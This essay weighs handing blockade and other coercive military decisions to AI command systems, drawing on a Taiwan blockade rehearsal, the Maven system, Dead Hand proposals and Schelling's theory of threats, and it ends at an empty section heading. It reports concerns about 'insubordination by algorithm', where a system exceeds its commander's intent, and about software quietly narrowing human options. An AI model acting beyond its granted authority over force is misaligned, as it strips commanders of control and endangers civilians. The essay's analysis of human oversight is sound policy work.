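# Delegating blockades and other coercive military decisions to AI command systems

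## What a blockade is meant to do, and which of its decisions a machine could take

A blockade is a declared military operation that stops all ships from entering or leaving an enemy's ports or coast. Navies have used blockades to cut armies off from food and ammunition. Governments have also used them to coerce other governments, which means making them choose differently through threats or limited harm.

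Coercion, unlike plain force, works only if the other side chooses to give in. A navy can seize an island without its owner's consent, but if it closes the island's harbour instead, it gets its way only if the blockaded government, the target, decides that giving in is better than going on without fuel. The same ships in the same places can be used to seize the island or to coerce its government, and an outside observer often can't tell which is intended.

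Writers on strategy divide coercion into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to keep the target from doing something, for example by threatening to bomb it if it crosses a river. Successful deterrence leaves the situation unchanged and can last for decades. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, aims to make the target do something or stop what it is already doing. Most scholars think compellence is harder, because the target has to change course publicly and its leaders then have to explain why.

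Most threats concern future harm, but a blockade is already causing harm, which the coercing government offers to end. The target has to judge how long the other side will keep going and whether the warships will leave if it complies. Meanwhile, the blockade costs both governments money every day and puts armed crews close to merchant sailors who have their own reasons for wanting to get through. Unlike a bombing threat, which a government can make in one speech, a blockade requires it to keep making decisions, ship by ship, for as long as the blockade lasts.

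A quarantine is narrower than a blockade and stops only certain ships or cargoes. Governments choose the name to avoid the legal status of a blockade, which carries its own conditions. In October 1962 the US Navy stopped ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba but let food and fuel through, and President Kennedy called this a quarantine. In an interception, a warship or coast guard cutter stops one vessel and usually boards and searches it. Blockades and quarantines both consist largely of interceptions and of voyages that shipowners cancel because they expect to be intercepted.

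### A rehearsal around Taiwan

On 29 and 30 December 2025 China rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan in an exercise called Justice Mission-2025. Public accounts of the exercise give some idea of the work a blockade involves. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, counted 18 navy ships and 14 coast guard ships, with a fifteenth coast guard ship on the second day. Chinese aircraft flew 201 sorties, 130 on the first day and 71 on the second, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's breakdown of the Taiwanese defence ministry's figures. Early reports had put the first day at 89, so Taiwan's own count for that day rose by almost half as more information came in.

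The coast guard's part in the exercise most closely resembles the daily work of a blockade. It said it drilled identification and verification, then interception and detention. Taiwanese officials told reporters that its ships had also practised boarding and seizing vessels in the shipping lanes off eastern Taiwan in the days before the exercise opened. The Institute for the Study of War expects the same division of labour in a real blockade, with the coast guard stopping merchant ships and presenting this as law enforcement, while the navy keeps foreign warships away.

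All of this followed a timetable, which *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, reconstructs hour by hour. At eight in the morning of the second day, fighters, bombers and warships north and south of Taiwan began what the Chinese command called blockade and control operations. An hour later, an army brigade on the mainland started firing rockets, at least 17 in all, into a zone north of the island. Around one in the afternoon, a different brigade fired 10 into a zone off the southwest. Planners had to keep ships, aircraft and rockets apart in waters and airspace that civilians were still using. Taiwan's government counted 941 civil flights affected.

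The exercise's announced themes included blockading key ports and "external line deterrence", which the Global Taiwan Institute reads as a warning to the United States and its allies. One operation can therefore put pressure on a target while deterring others from helping it, so a person or program planning it has to account for at least two sets of reactions.

China set the schedule for Justice Mission-2025 and ended it within three days. A blockade would run for weeks or months against shipowners and governments trying to defeat it. Neither Reed and colleagues nor the two institutes mention AI in the exercise. The exercise is useful as a measure of the workload that a military might want to hand to software.

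### Six decisions and four levels of authority

An AI command system is software that turns military information into recommended or issued orders. People can give such a system more or less authority, and four levels cover most of the range:

- **It advises.** The system produces a finding or a recommendation, and a person composes and sends any order.
- **It acts on approval.** The system prepares the order and holds it until a person agrees.
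- **It acts unless stopped.** The system sends the order after a set interval if nobody objects.
- **It acts alone.** The system sends the order without giving anyone the chance to object.

The largest step on that list is in the middle, from a system that needs approval to one that acts unless stopped. If the watch officer is busy when an alert appears, the first does nothing and the merchant ship sails on, while the second sends the boarding party.

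These levels describe what people permit software to do, but software might exceed its permission. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) worry about "insubordination by algorithm", in which a system does things nobody programmed or foresaw and so goes beyond its commander's intent.

A blockade involves at least six kinds of decision, and a government could set a different level of delegation for each.

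| Decision | Advises | Acts on approval | Acts unless stopped | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing to blockade | Compares a blockade with other measures and forecasts the target's reply | Drafts the full order for the head of government to sign | Starts the blockade a set time after a named provocation, unless the government cancels | Starts it when its own assessment meets conditions that the government set earlier |
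| Drawing the area and the exemptions | Maps traffic and estimates who would lose what | Prepares coordinates and notices, and publishes them once an officer agrees | Moves the line or drops an exemption after a waiting period | Redraws both as traffic changes |
| Tracking and sorting ships | Points out doubtful ships to an analyst | Proposes a label for each ship, which counts once an analyst confirms it | Labels ships and leaves analysts a short time to object | Labels every ship and passes the labels on |
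| Ordering an interception | Ranks the ships worth stopping and the cutters that could reach them | Sends the order when a commander agrees | Sends the order at the end of a countdown | Dispatches cutters or uncrewed boats itself |
| Using force against a ship that refuses | Estimates the ship's intentions and lists the responses that the rules allow | Aims, and fires when an officer consents | Fires at the end of a countdown unless an officer aborts | Chooses the moment and fires |
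| Easing or lifting the measure | Reports signs that the target is complying | Drafts the order to stand down | Lifts the measure on a set date unless the government extends it | Lifts it when its sensors show compliance |

The first row covers the political decision, and its right-hand cells may look far-fetched. They describe a tripwire, where the government decides in advance which act will make it deploy the ships and software watches for that act. Governments are more likely to use AI for advice, but even then they hand over part of the decision. M.L.R. Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), argues that AI differs from earlier military technologies because it works directly on how people think about strategy. It can shape how they interpret a purpose, which alternatives they come up with and how they weigh them. A cabinet that picks from a machine's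 list of four options has made a choice, but without discussing any option the machine left out.

Drawing the blockade area means setting coordinates, dates and the cargoes that may pass. These choices determine who gets hurt, which is hard to see on a chart. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) models the closure of twelve straits and canals and traces how the missing goods affect the factories that needed them. In the model, closing the Strait of Hormuz reduced South Korea's production by about 10 percent of its GDP, compared with 2.8 percent for the world, without accounting for pipelines that bypass the strait. Some losses fell on economies that sell nothing through the closed passage. The model covers closed straits rather than a closed coast and leaves out emergency stocks, so its figures show who is exposed but don't forecast the effects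 of any real closure. Its main finding, that the value of the blocked cargo is a poor measure of the damage, still applies to blockades. A planning tool that granted exemptions by cargo value would protect the wrong shipments, and might badly hurt a neutral country whose goodwill the blockading government needs.

A further, practical reason to keep software from moving the line by itself is that captains and pilots can only obey a line they know about. According to the Institute for the Study of War, large closed zones strengthen a blockade even when there are too few ships to police them, because many captains and pilots obey the warnings. In Justice Mission-2025, the Chinese command published five zones at the start, and the maritime safety authority added two more later that day. Reed and colleagues found that an eighth went out over the radio but never appeared in a published warning.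 A line that software adjusted every few hours would be even harder to follow, and some of the ships that crossed it would be innocent.

Of the six decisions, tracking and sorting suits a machine best, because there is a lot of data, the work is repetitive, and much of the raw material is already digital. Most large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System. Reed and colleagues used those signals to confirm that Chinese coast guard ships were off northern Taiwan by noon on the first day. A crew can switch the signal off or falsify it, so a blockading navy has to compare it with radar and images. Even then, an image can only show that a ship is a tanker, and the navy needs documents and informants to learn who owns the oil, where it is going and whether an exemption covers it. This is a bigger problem in a quarantine than in a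 full blockade. When nothing may pass, the navy mostly needs to know where a ship is heading, but when only weapons are forbidden, it needs to know what is in the containers. The narrower, more moderate measure therefore depends more on whatever does the sorting.

Errors in sorting ships also affect later decisions. A commander who must personally approve every interception still chooses from a list. If software labelled the ships and nobody checked the labels, the commander approves only the last step of a mostly completed decision. Assessing the level of authority at one stage therefore requires looking at the earlier stages.

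Ordering interceptions is partly a problem of scarcity. Ten Chinese coast guard ships operated around Taiwan's main island on the first day of the exercise, and a cutter that is searching one freighter cannot search another. Choosing which ships to stop, and with what, is a matching problem that computers handle well. The difficulty is the radio link. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, points out that a warship can lose its connection through jamming, equipment failure or the position of a satellite, and may switch off its own transmitters to avoid detection. Babick concludes that shipboard AI has to run on the ship's own hardware. If so, it matters whether the power to veto an order is held aboard or ashore. If a headquarters ashore holds it and the link fails, a shipboard system with permission to act unless stopped will act alone without anyone having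 decided that it should.

When a ship refuses to stop, the intercepting crew can hail it again, fire across its bow, shoot at its engines or board it against resistance. Each step is more likely than the last to kill sailors whose country has no part in the dispute. Some weapons can already act without a human operator. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, cite reports that Ukrainian forces have flown the Saker Scout, a drone that recognises objects by machine learning, in a fully autonomous mode. However, identifying Russian forces on a battlefield is easier than judging whether a tanker's captain is defiant, frightened or listening on the wrong radio channel.

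The decision to ease or lift the blockade gets the least attention, but coercion depends on it, since a target has little reason to comply if the harm continues regardless. This is the only stage at which a machine with full authority would end harm rather than begin or extend it. Its typical mistake would be to release the pressure on a target that had only pretended to give way. Someone would also have to define compliance in terms that a sensor can check, such as "the missiles have left the island." The Institute for the Study of War thinks Justice Mission-2025 was partly meant to deter Taiwan's leaders from policies that support the island's sovereignty, but a satellite can't detect whether a government has stopped pursuing such policies.

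### What military AI does now

Trabucco and Larsen describe a shift from AI inside single weapons to AI in command and control, which is how commanders direct and coordinate their forces. Israel has used a system called Gospel to turn drone, satellite and sensor data into targeting information, and another called Lavender to help identify combatants. The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military.

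*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a strike passes through Maven. The system puts information from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 of them. Computer-vision models find likely military targets in drone or satellite video and draw yellow boxes around them. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user then selects an object, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without changing screens. In terms of the four levels, Maven advises on what an object is and what to send against it, and at the last step it comes close to acting on approval.

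Maven's gains are mainly in speed and labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of over 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 military targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a later total of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures measure output, but a navy sorting merchant ships would need to know how often the analysts were right about what lay inside the yellow box.

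The number of people using Maven at the Pentagon grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, Harper reports. All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, have it, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO's own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for the alliance's classified network, for missions as well as exercises (NATO, 2026). It will run AI models from different makers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. Janes (2026) reported in the spring that NATO's command in Norfolk, which is responsible for the Atlantic, was due to receive the system from April or May.

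A blockade needs endurance more than speed, and the tools are weaker at planning for endurance. Stanley acknowledged in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that the Iran war exposed the lack of a good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The Pentagon is now adding supply, readiness, budgets and simulation to Maven. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed similar software for planning daily air missions, a process that now follows a 72-hour cycle. It found that writing the software was a smaller problem than getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets that no program can reach. A fleet that had to rotate its ships through a cordon for six months would probably have the same problem. NATO has taken a small step towards the forecasting a government would want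 before choosing a blockade. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, its version of Maven automated some of the script and some of the simulated enemy's responses.

Large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in words, have reached far more people than Maven has. The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that by the start of September 2026 the portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million and was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok. ChatGPT is approved there for unclassified work, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In July, sailors at the US Pacific Fleet's base in Hawaii were learning to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

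Chatbots on classified networks bear more directly on command. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. When the deals became public in May 2026, Obis (2026) noted in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* that it was unclear when the models would be available. Anthropic's Claude was already on those networks, the first model there, and has supplied the language model inside Maven. A former Maven official quoted by CSIS said that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, which is very close to advising on whether and how to coerce. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over contract terms that barred Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal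 agencies to stop using it within six months.

There is good public evidence that AI helps militaries find and label objects and match forces to them in strikes, and a blockade requires both jobs. AI help with planning is partly in service and partly a proposal. CSIS describes no case of Maven sorting merchant ships or assigning a boarding party, but its subject is strikes, so the omission doesn't show whether any navy uses AI in this way, in the 2026 blockade of Iranian ports or anywhere else. Neither CSIS nor CSET names a state that has let a machine order a blockade. In the strikes that CSIS describes, a person gives the order, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

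## Three views on who should give the order

Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will decide what to shoot covers only the last step of a strike. It doesn't settle who should decide to blockade a coast or send a boarding party. Writers on military AI take roughly three positions. Some would give machines more of these decisions. Others would let machines advise but have a person give the orders that matter. The rest think the choice to use force or threats depends on human judgement that machines can't supply and may erode.

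Hardly any of the writers who hold these views discuss blockades. Most write about nuclear war, where a leader may have minutes to decide and nobody can undo a mistake, and the others write about war in general. A blockade is slower and easier to reverse, so some of their arguments are weaker when applied to blockades and others are stronger.

### Delegating more

Speed is the usual reason for giving a machine authority. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) trace how the time to answer a nuclear attack has shrunk in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. In that time the president has to learn of the attack, choose a response and get the order out over damaged communications.

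A freighter making 15 knots takes four hours to cover 60 nautical miles, and a government can spend weeks deciding whether to blockade. Speed matters less in these cases than when dozens of small boats try to run the blockade together, or when a missile battery ashore opens fire on the blockading ships.

Those moments also strain coordination. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries want algorithms partly to direct crewed and uncrewed forces together. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also notes that uncrewed craft can stay out for months because they have no crew to relieve. Autocrats have a further motive, which few would state publicly. They often distrust their own soldiers, and robotic forces would let a small group of loyalists run more of the military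 from a central post. A blockade would give such a ruler reason to worry, because coast guard crews have to detain foreign sailors week after week. Horowitz presents this as a prediction about autocracies and doesn't recommend it.

People also get tired and angry. Horowitz, who wants humans to keep control of nuclear launch, grants that algorithms might improve performance where exhausted or badly trained people now make fatal mistakes. Lowther and McGiffin credit AI with weighing alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner". Replying to critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complains that sceptics apply a double standard when they expect a machine to be right every time, since people err through stress, bias and groupthink. Lowther adds that nuclear safety has always relied on layers of checks because no individual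 is perfect.

This argument suits a blockade better than the argument from speed does. A crew in its fourth month on station, harassed daily by small boats, may well shoot too soon. Software doesn't tire, but a fault in it would affect every ship that ran it, whereas tired officers make their mistakes separately.

### Commitment, and threats that leave something to chance

Speed, coordination and steadiness are reasons to let a machine carry out a decision, while the commitment argument is a reason to hand the decision over to the machine as well.

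Suppose a government threatens to sink any tanker that crosses its blockade line. Sinking a neutral tanker would cause an oil spill, a dispute with the country whose flag it flew and perhaps a war. The target knows this, so it has good reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, calls this a threat's "built-in implausibility" and lists four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose by backing down, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational.

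The standard example of binding oneself comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, though both would rather swerve than crash. A blog post, *nash equilibrium* (2016), describes how to win by ripping out the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window. The other driver must then swerve or die. A government could bind itself similarly by giving software an order that nobody can cancel.

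Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen, still has time to swerve, and has not thrown out their own. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails as a deterrent because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it.

Throwing away the wheel makes disaster certain if the other side holds firm, and a government may not want to risk that much on its prediction of what another government will do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a milder device, the threat that leaves something to chance. Ordinarily a threatener has to say that it *will* act. If it says only that it *may* act, it admits that it still has a choice, and the target will guess that it would choose not to. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. Two armed forces on high alert may end up at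 war because of a false alarm or a panicking officer, even if both governments want peace. A target that causes a crisis therefore risks war even if its opponent is sensible.

In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat is credible because an accident could happen at any moment at that speed, even though nobody would believe the driver would crash on purpose. The driver shares the danger from the start and can end it by slowing down once the gun is gone.

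Schelling also put the trade-off into algebra. Let the target gain 1 if it defies the threat and nothing happens, get 0 if it complies, and lose *X* if the harm occurs. The threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses *Y* if the harm occurs. Let *p* be the chance that defiance sets off the harm. The harm may also occur by accident before the target has had time to comply, with a chance of *a* times *p*. The threat is worth making only if

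1/(1 + *X*) < *p* < 1/(*a*(1 + *Y*)).

If *p* is below the lower limit, the target does better by defying. If it is above the upper limit, the risk of an accident is so high that the threatener does better by making no threat. Suppose each side would lose 9, which makes the lower limit 1 in 10. If an accident is half as likely as harm after defiance, the upper limit is 1 in 5, and a threat with *p* between the two limits is worth making. If an accident is just as likely as harm after defiance, the upper limit is also 1 in 10, and no threat is worth making.

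In a machine, *a* reflects how often the machine mistakes obedience for defiance. Schelling compares *a* to a watchdog's tendency to bite innocent passers-by, which usually rises with its tendency to bite intruders. A blockading government that wants its software to frighten captains therefore needs that software to recognize which captains are obeying. Sensors do this poorly when a cargo is exempt or a radio has failed.

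The algebra also assumes that both sides know *p*. Schelling warns that a government can't just announce that yesterday it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war and today it is 7 per cent. It has to do things that leave everyone less sure of staying in control. The owner of a complicated AI system may have no good estimate of *p* either, in which case the owner can't tell whether the threat is too weak to work or too dangerous to make.

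Schelling saw an advantage in threatening modest risks. A government that threatens certain war and has misjudged its target must fight or be exposed as a bluffer. If it threatens only a one-in-twenty risk of war, it has nineteen chances in twenty of escaping the consequences of its mistake. Schelling pictured a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger grows as the enemy moves from one to the next. A blockade can work this way without any AI, because no government fully controls what happens at each interception.

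AI could strengthen such threats in either form. Software that follows a published rule works like the missing steering wheel. Many lightly supervised boats and drones near foreign ships would add to the risk of an accident. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) argues against automating launch but states the case for it fairly. Johnson discusses Schelling's "little black box", an automatic device. The less its owner can interfere with it, the less an enemy gains by testing the owner's nerve. Such a device could also help governments save face, because stepping back looks less like losing a contest of nerve if the danger comes from outside both of them.

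### Perimeter and the American proposals

The nearest real example is a Soviet system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. Horowitz notes disagreement over how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most versions, the system would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to reach the General Staff, the military high command. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. Some people would therefore remain in the chain. In Lowther and McGiffin's version, the rockets transmit authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, which then launch. They add that the leadership had to switch the system on and meant to do so only if it feared losing command. A former head of Russia's missile forces has described Perimeter as improved and still functioning.

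Perimeter used no machine learning, and it may have reduced the pressure for speed. If retaliation no longer depended on the leaders' survival, they could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching first. This is a serious argument for automation, but it assumes that silence signals catastrophe. That may well be true of silence from the capital in a nuclear war, but warships lose contact with headquarters for far more ordinary reasons. A fleet that treated lost contact as permission to act would often act when there had been no attack.

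Lowther and McGiffin wrote in a 2019 article that the United States "may need to develop" an automated response of its own. The president would decide in advance how to answer various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fits and direct the forces. They listed this as a fourth option, after building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking pre-emptively on warning, and putting rivals under the same time pressure. They wrote that Washington's choice among these options was "not our primary concern" and that AI was no panacea.

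Their later proposal, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), is more exact. A newly elected president would work through a set of scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the chosen response that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary, visibly giving up control over the response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before a warning went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

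Lowther and McGiffin say this design avoids giving AI "decision-making authority", and they oppose using general AI, which could attempt any task. Their claim about authority holds only if the president's earlier choice counts as the whole decision. In automatic mode, the software still decides which scenario the attack resembles, and an attack that fits none of them well would get the response chosen for the closest one. In the terms used above for blockades, the system acts alone within limits a person has set.

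Critics oversimplified the proposal. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it as giving AI control of the launch button, which leaves out the president's advance choices and the three other options. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the idea should not be revived. Lowther protested that opponents had attacked a straw man. Few writers defend fully delegating any comparable decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on human control in November 2024.

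Lowther and McGiffin propose an automated response to a nuclear strike, not software that would start a blockade or fire on merchant ships. Another article in War on the Rocks considers how a state might use automation offensively. For example, Russia might invade Estonia or Poland and use an automated nuclear threat to keep NATO out.

A blockading state could imitate this on a smaller scale by publishing a rule that software will close a port if the target takes a certain step. The rule would help only if the target believed that the government couldn't cancel it. Horowitz writes that leaders generally try to avoid tying their hands over escalation, which is one reason to doubt that they will automate, but he puts more weight on the fact that militaries want their systems to work. Whether automation makes threats more believable is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun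 to test it in surveys about nuclear threats.

### AI advises and a person orders

Most official policy reflects this view, and Horowitz gives the most careful defence of it. He thinks fear of AI and enthusiasm for it can both be right at different times. People often trust a new technology more than they should and stop looking for its errors, which psychologists call automation bias. After some accidents, they trust it less than its improved performance warrants. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. The worst time to give a system authority is therefore early on, when buyers are keenest. Distrust has drawbacks too, since officers may ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm.

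Horowitz expects a nuclear power to keep its slow human procedures if it is sure it could survive a first strike and retaliate. A power that fears losing its weapons, such as North Korea or Pakistan, has more reason to automate. Horowitz doesn't apply this reasoning to blockades, but it extends to them. A navy that can let a suspicious ship pass today and stop it tomorrow has time to wait for an officer's approval, while one with few cutters, working within range of enemy missiles, will be more willing to let software decide.

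AI can also give decision-makers more time when it is used as an adviser. An algorithm that recognises a missile launch sooner leaves the president longer to think. A system that spots a suspicious tanker two days away gives a government two days to ask the flag state about its cargo. This benefit disappears if the navy uses those two days to process more tankers instead.

Horowitz also wants an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to reduce misunderstandings at sea. States would share information about the systems they deploy, so that others would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Horowitz admits that the arrangement would work best in peacetime and that nobody can see from outside how much autonomy a vessel has, and both problems would arise in a blockade.

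CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Jensen and colleagues at the think tank's Futures Lab, is more hopeful and treats AI as an advantage in bargaining. Rivals find restraint harder when they know little about each other's strength and resolve. A government that can process more information can better judge when pressure will work and when it has become dangerous. On this view, algorithms that reduce uncertainty should make deterrence steadier, with humans still deciding strategy.

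CSIS tested part of this in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear state whose treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime territorial dispute with Purple, a rival nuclear state. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and the other didn't know what they were. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. Purple then attacked Orange, and later struck Green, whatever the players had done.

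The two groups' first-round strategies did not differ significantly. Over 60 per cent of the players in each group mixed different kinds of pressure, and none relied on military options alone. Those who didn't know Purple's capabilities sought more diplomatic contact. Players in both groups worried that Purple's software might misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack.

CSIS overstates the result when it treats it as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With 29 people, the experiment could reveal only a large difference. It also varied what players knew about a rival's AI and gave them no AI adviser of their own. The organisers had scripted Purple's escalation, so the game couldn't show whether the players' choices would have calmed a real opponent. CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on history would rarely predict war, because wars are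 rare. If so, the algorithm might also miss the start of a real one. The game does show experienced officials treating a crisis as a question of other people's intentions, even when told about the machines involved.

An arrangement in which the human role changes with the situation comes from the US National Defense University. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that events now move too fast across sea, air, space and computer networks for fixed points of human approval. Annett distinguishes three positions for the commander:

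- A human *in* the loop approves an action before it happens. This gives legal clarity and control over escalation when a decision commits the state to something.
- A human *on* the loop supervises while the machine takes the initiative, and can step in.
- A human *near* the loop influences the aims, the thresholds and the way the machine frames the options.

Authority would move between them as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation changed. Annett and her colleagues call the combined design SYNTHComm. In a blockade, software might label ordinary coastal traffic with an officer ready to correct it, but wait for approval before sending a boarding party to a ship with a naval escort. Blockades involve routine and dangerous work in the same hour, so a single level of control would be either too slow for the routine work or too loose for the dangerous work.

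When tempo and escalation risk rise together, as they do when an escort turns towards a cutter, Annett gives no rule for whether the machine should lead because tempo is high or wait because risk is high. Someone, or some program, also has to notice that the situation has changed and return authority to a person in time. If a program does this, it controls when humans take part in the decision.

### Keeping AI out of the choice to coerce

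The case for reserving the decision to give the order to people starts with an economic distinction between prediction and judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a ship is carrying weapons, given its course and history. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as whether stopping the weapons is worth a fight with a neutral country. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases organisations' need for the judgement that goes with it.

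Sometimes a commander can supply the judgement in advance. If the conditions for an action are precise, one human decision can govern thousands of cases, and the machine can do the rest. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept automation where the data are plentiful as well. In their scheme, set out here with blockade examples added in brackets, the tasks of war fall into four groups:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
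|---|---|---|
| Aims easy to define | Machines have the advantage in logistics and administration (scheduling fuel and crew changes) | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong thing (firing on a ship whose radio has failed) |
| Aims hard to define | People and machines work together on intelligence and planning (working out who owns a cargo) | People have the advantage in strategy and command (choosing whether to blockade) |

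An AI system deciding whether to impose a blockade would have few past cases to learn from, and each had its own politics. Data also cannot settle how much hardship a government may impose on civilians to win a concession. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that war may not supply the good data and clear judgement that make commercial AI useful.

This is also the best answer to Lowther and McGiffin. In their proposal, the president exercises judgement in peacetime and the machine applies it later, which works to the extent that the president has foreseen the situation. A missile attack on American soil is easier to define in advance than a provocation, and a target that knew the rule would look for a provocation just outside it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to use similar tactics, either acting in ways the machine's training data didn't cover or feeding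 it false data. The enemy might also present military targets that are morally awkward to attack. A blockaded government could put medical supplies and foreign journalists on the ships that carry its fuel.

Goldfarb and Lindsay don't call for a ban on AI in planning or command, and they question the common claim that it will speed up war and escalation. They think AI may make wars longer and less decisive, because each side will attack the other's judgement and make its aims less clear. They wrote before language models could discuss a government's aims at length. Current systems will readily suggest how to weigh a neutral country's anger against the benefit of stopping a weapons shipment. The division between human and machine tasks must therefore depend on more than what machines can produce, including who is entitled to set a state's aims and answer for them, and whether a fluent recommendation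 reflects the government's real aims.

Johnson approaches the problem from psychology. In a crisis, a government has to show that it is determined but will hold fire for now, and the other side has to notice both signals. Johnson thinks this takes empathy and experience, and that at machine speed the subtler signals will be lost before anyone can consider them. Leaders also tend to overrate their control of events and to see adversaries as more disciplined than they are. If a software fault makes a blockading drone ram a fishing boat, the blockaded country's leaders may think the ramming was ordered.

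Advocates of delegation can also argue from human psychology. They want to remove revenge, fear and anger from the decision, and Johnson writes about all three at length. He accepts that AI might ease a leader's mental load, but expects it to quicken the pace and leave less time for discussion, so that existing misperceptions harden. He acknowledges that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive because there are so few nuclear crises to study. He describes how things could go wrong but doesn't show how often they would.

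Johnson, like Lowther and McGiffin, is concerned with a moment at which a machine takes over. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes a gradual loss of control. It compares a commander to an orchestra's conductor, who stays on the podium while others increasingly set the tempo and choose the score. Each shortlist that software draws up saves time, and the commander still signs every order, but over months the commander seriously considers a narrower range of options. Project Ploughshares calls this "cognitive compression".

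The danger is greater for coercion than for many other military tasks, because waiting is often one of the best options. Project Ploughshares cites the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on people's tendency to act even when inaction would turn out better. A program that a navy has built to generate courses of action might give a minister four ways to tighten a blockade without listing the option of waiting another week.

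Project Ploughshares wants rules and designs that preserve human agency, and it assumes that AI has already entered command. It does not draft a rule that would bar AI from a cabinet's deliberations, and neither do Johnson or Goldfarb and Lindsay. Such a rule would be hard to keep. A government could forbid software to recommend a blockade and still receive a paper that an official had drafted with a chatbot, based on intelligence that other software had sorted. It could more easily require people to list the options, including waiting, before they consult a machine about any of them.

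### Where they disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement concerns values, such as whether a state may ever let a machine start something that kills people. Much of it, though, turns on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Do AI advisers recommend force more readily than experienced people would in the same crisis?
- Does an officer who has to approve a machine's recommendation catch its mistakes, even when tired and short of time?
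- Do machine-speed responses leave governments enough time to stop a confrontation at sea once it has begun?
- Does a target take a threat more seriously when it believes that a machine controls whether the harm happens?
- Can a government define defiance and compliance well enough in advance for a machine to punish the one and stop for the other?

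## Do AI advisers favour force?

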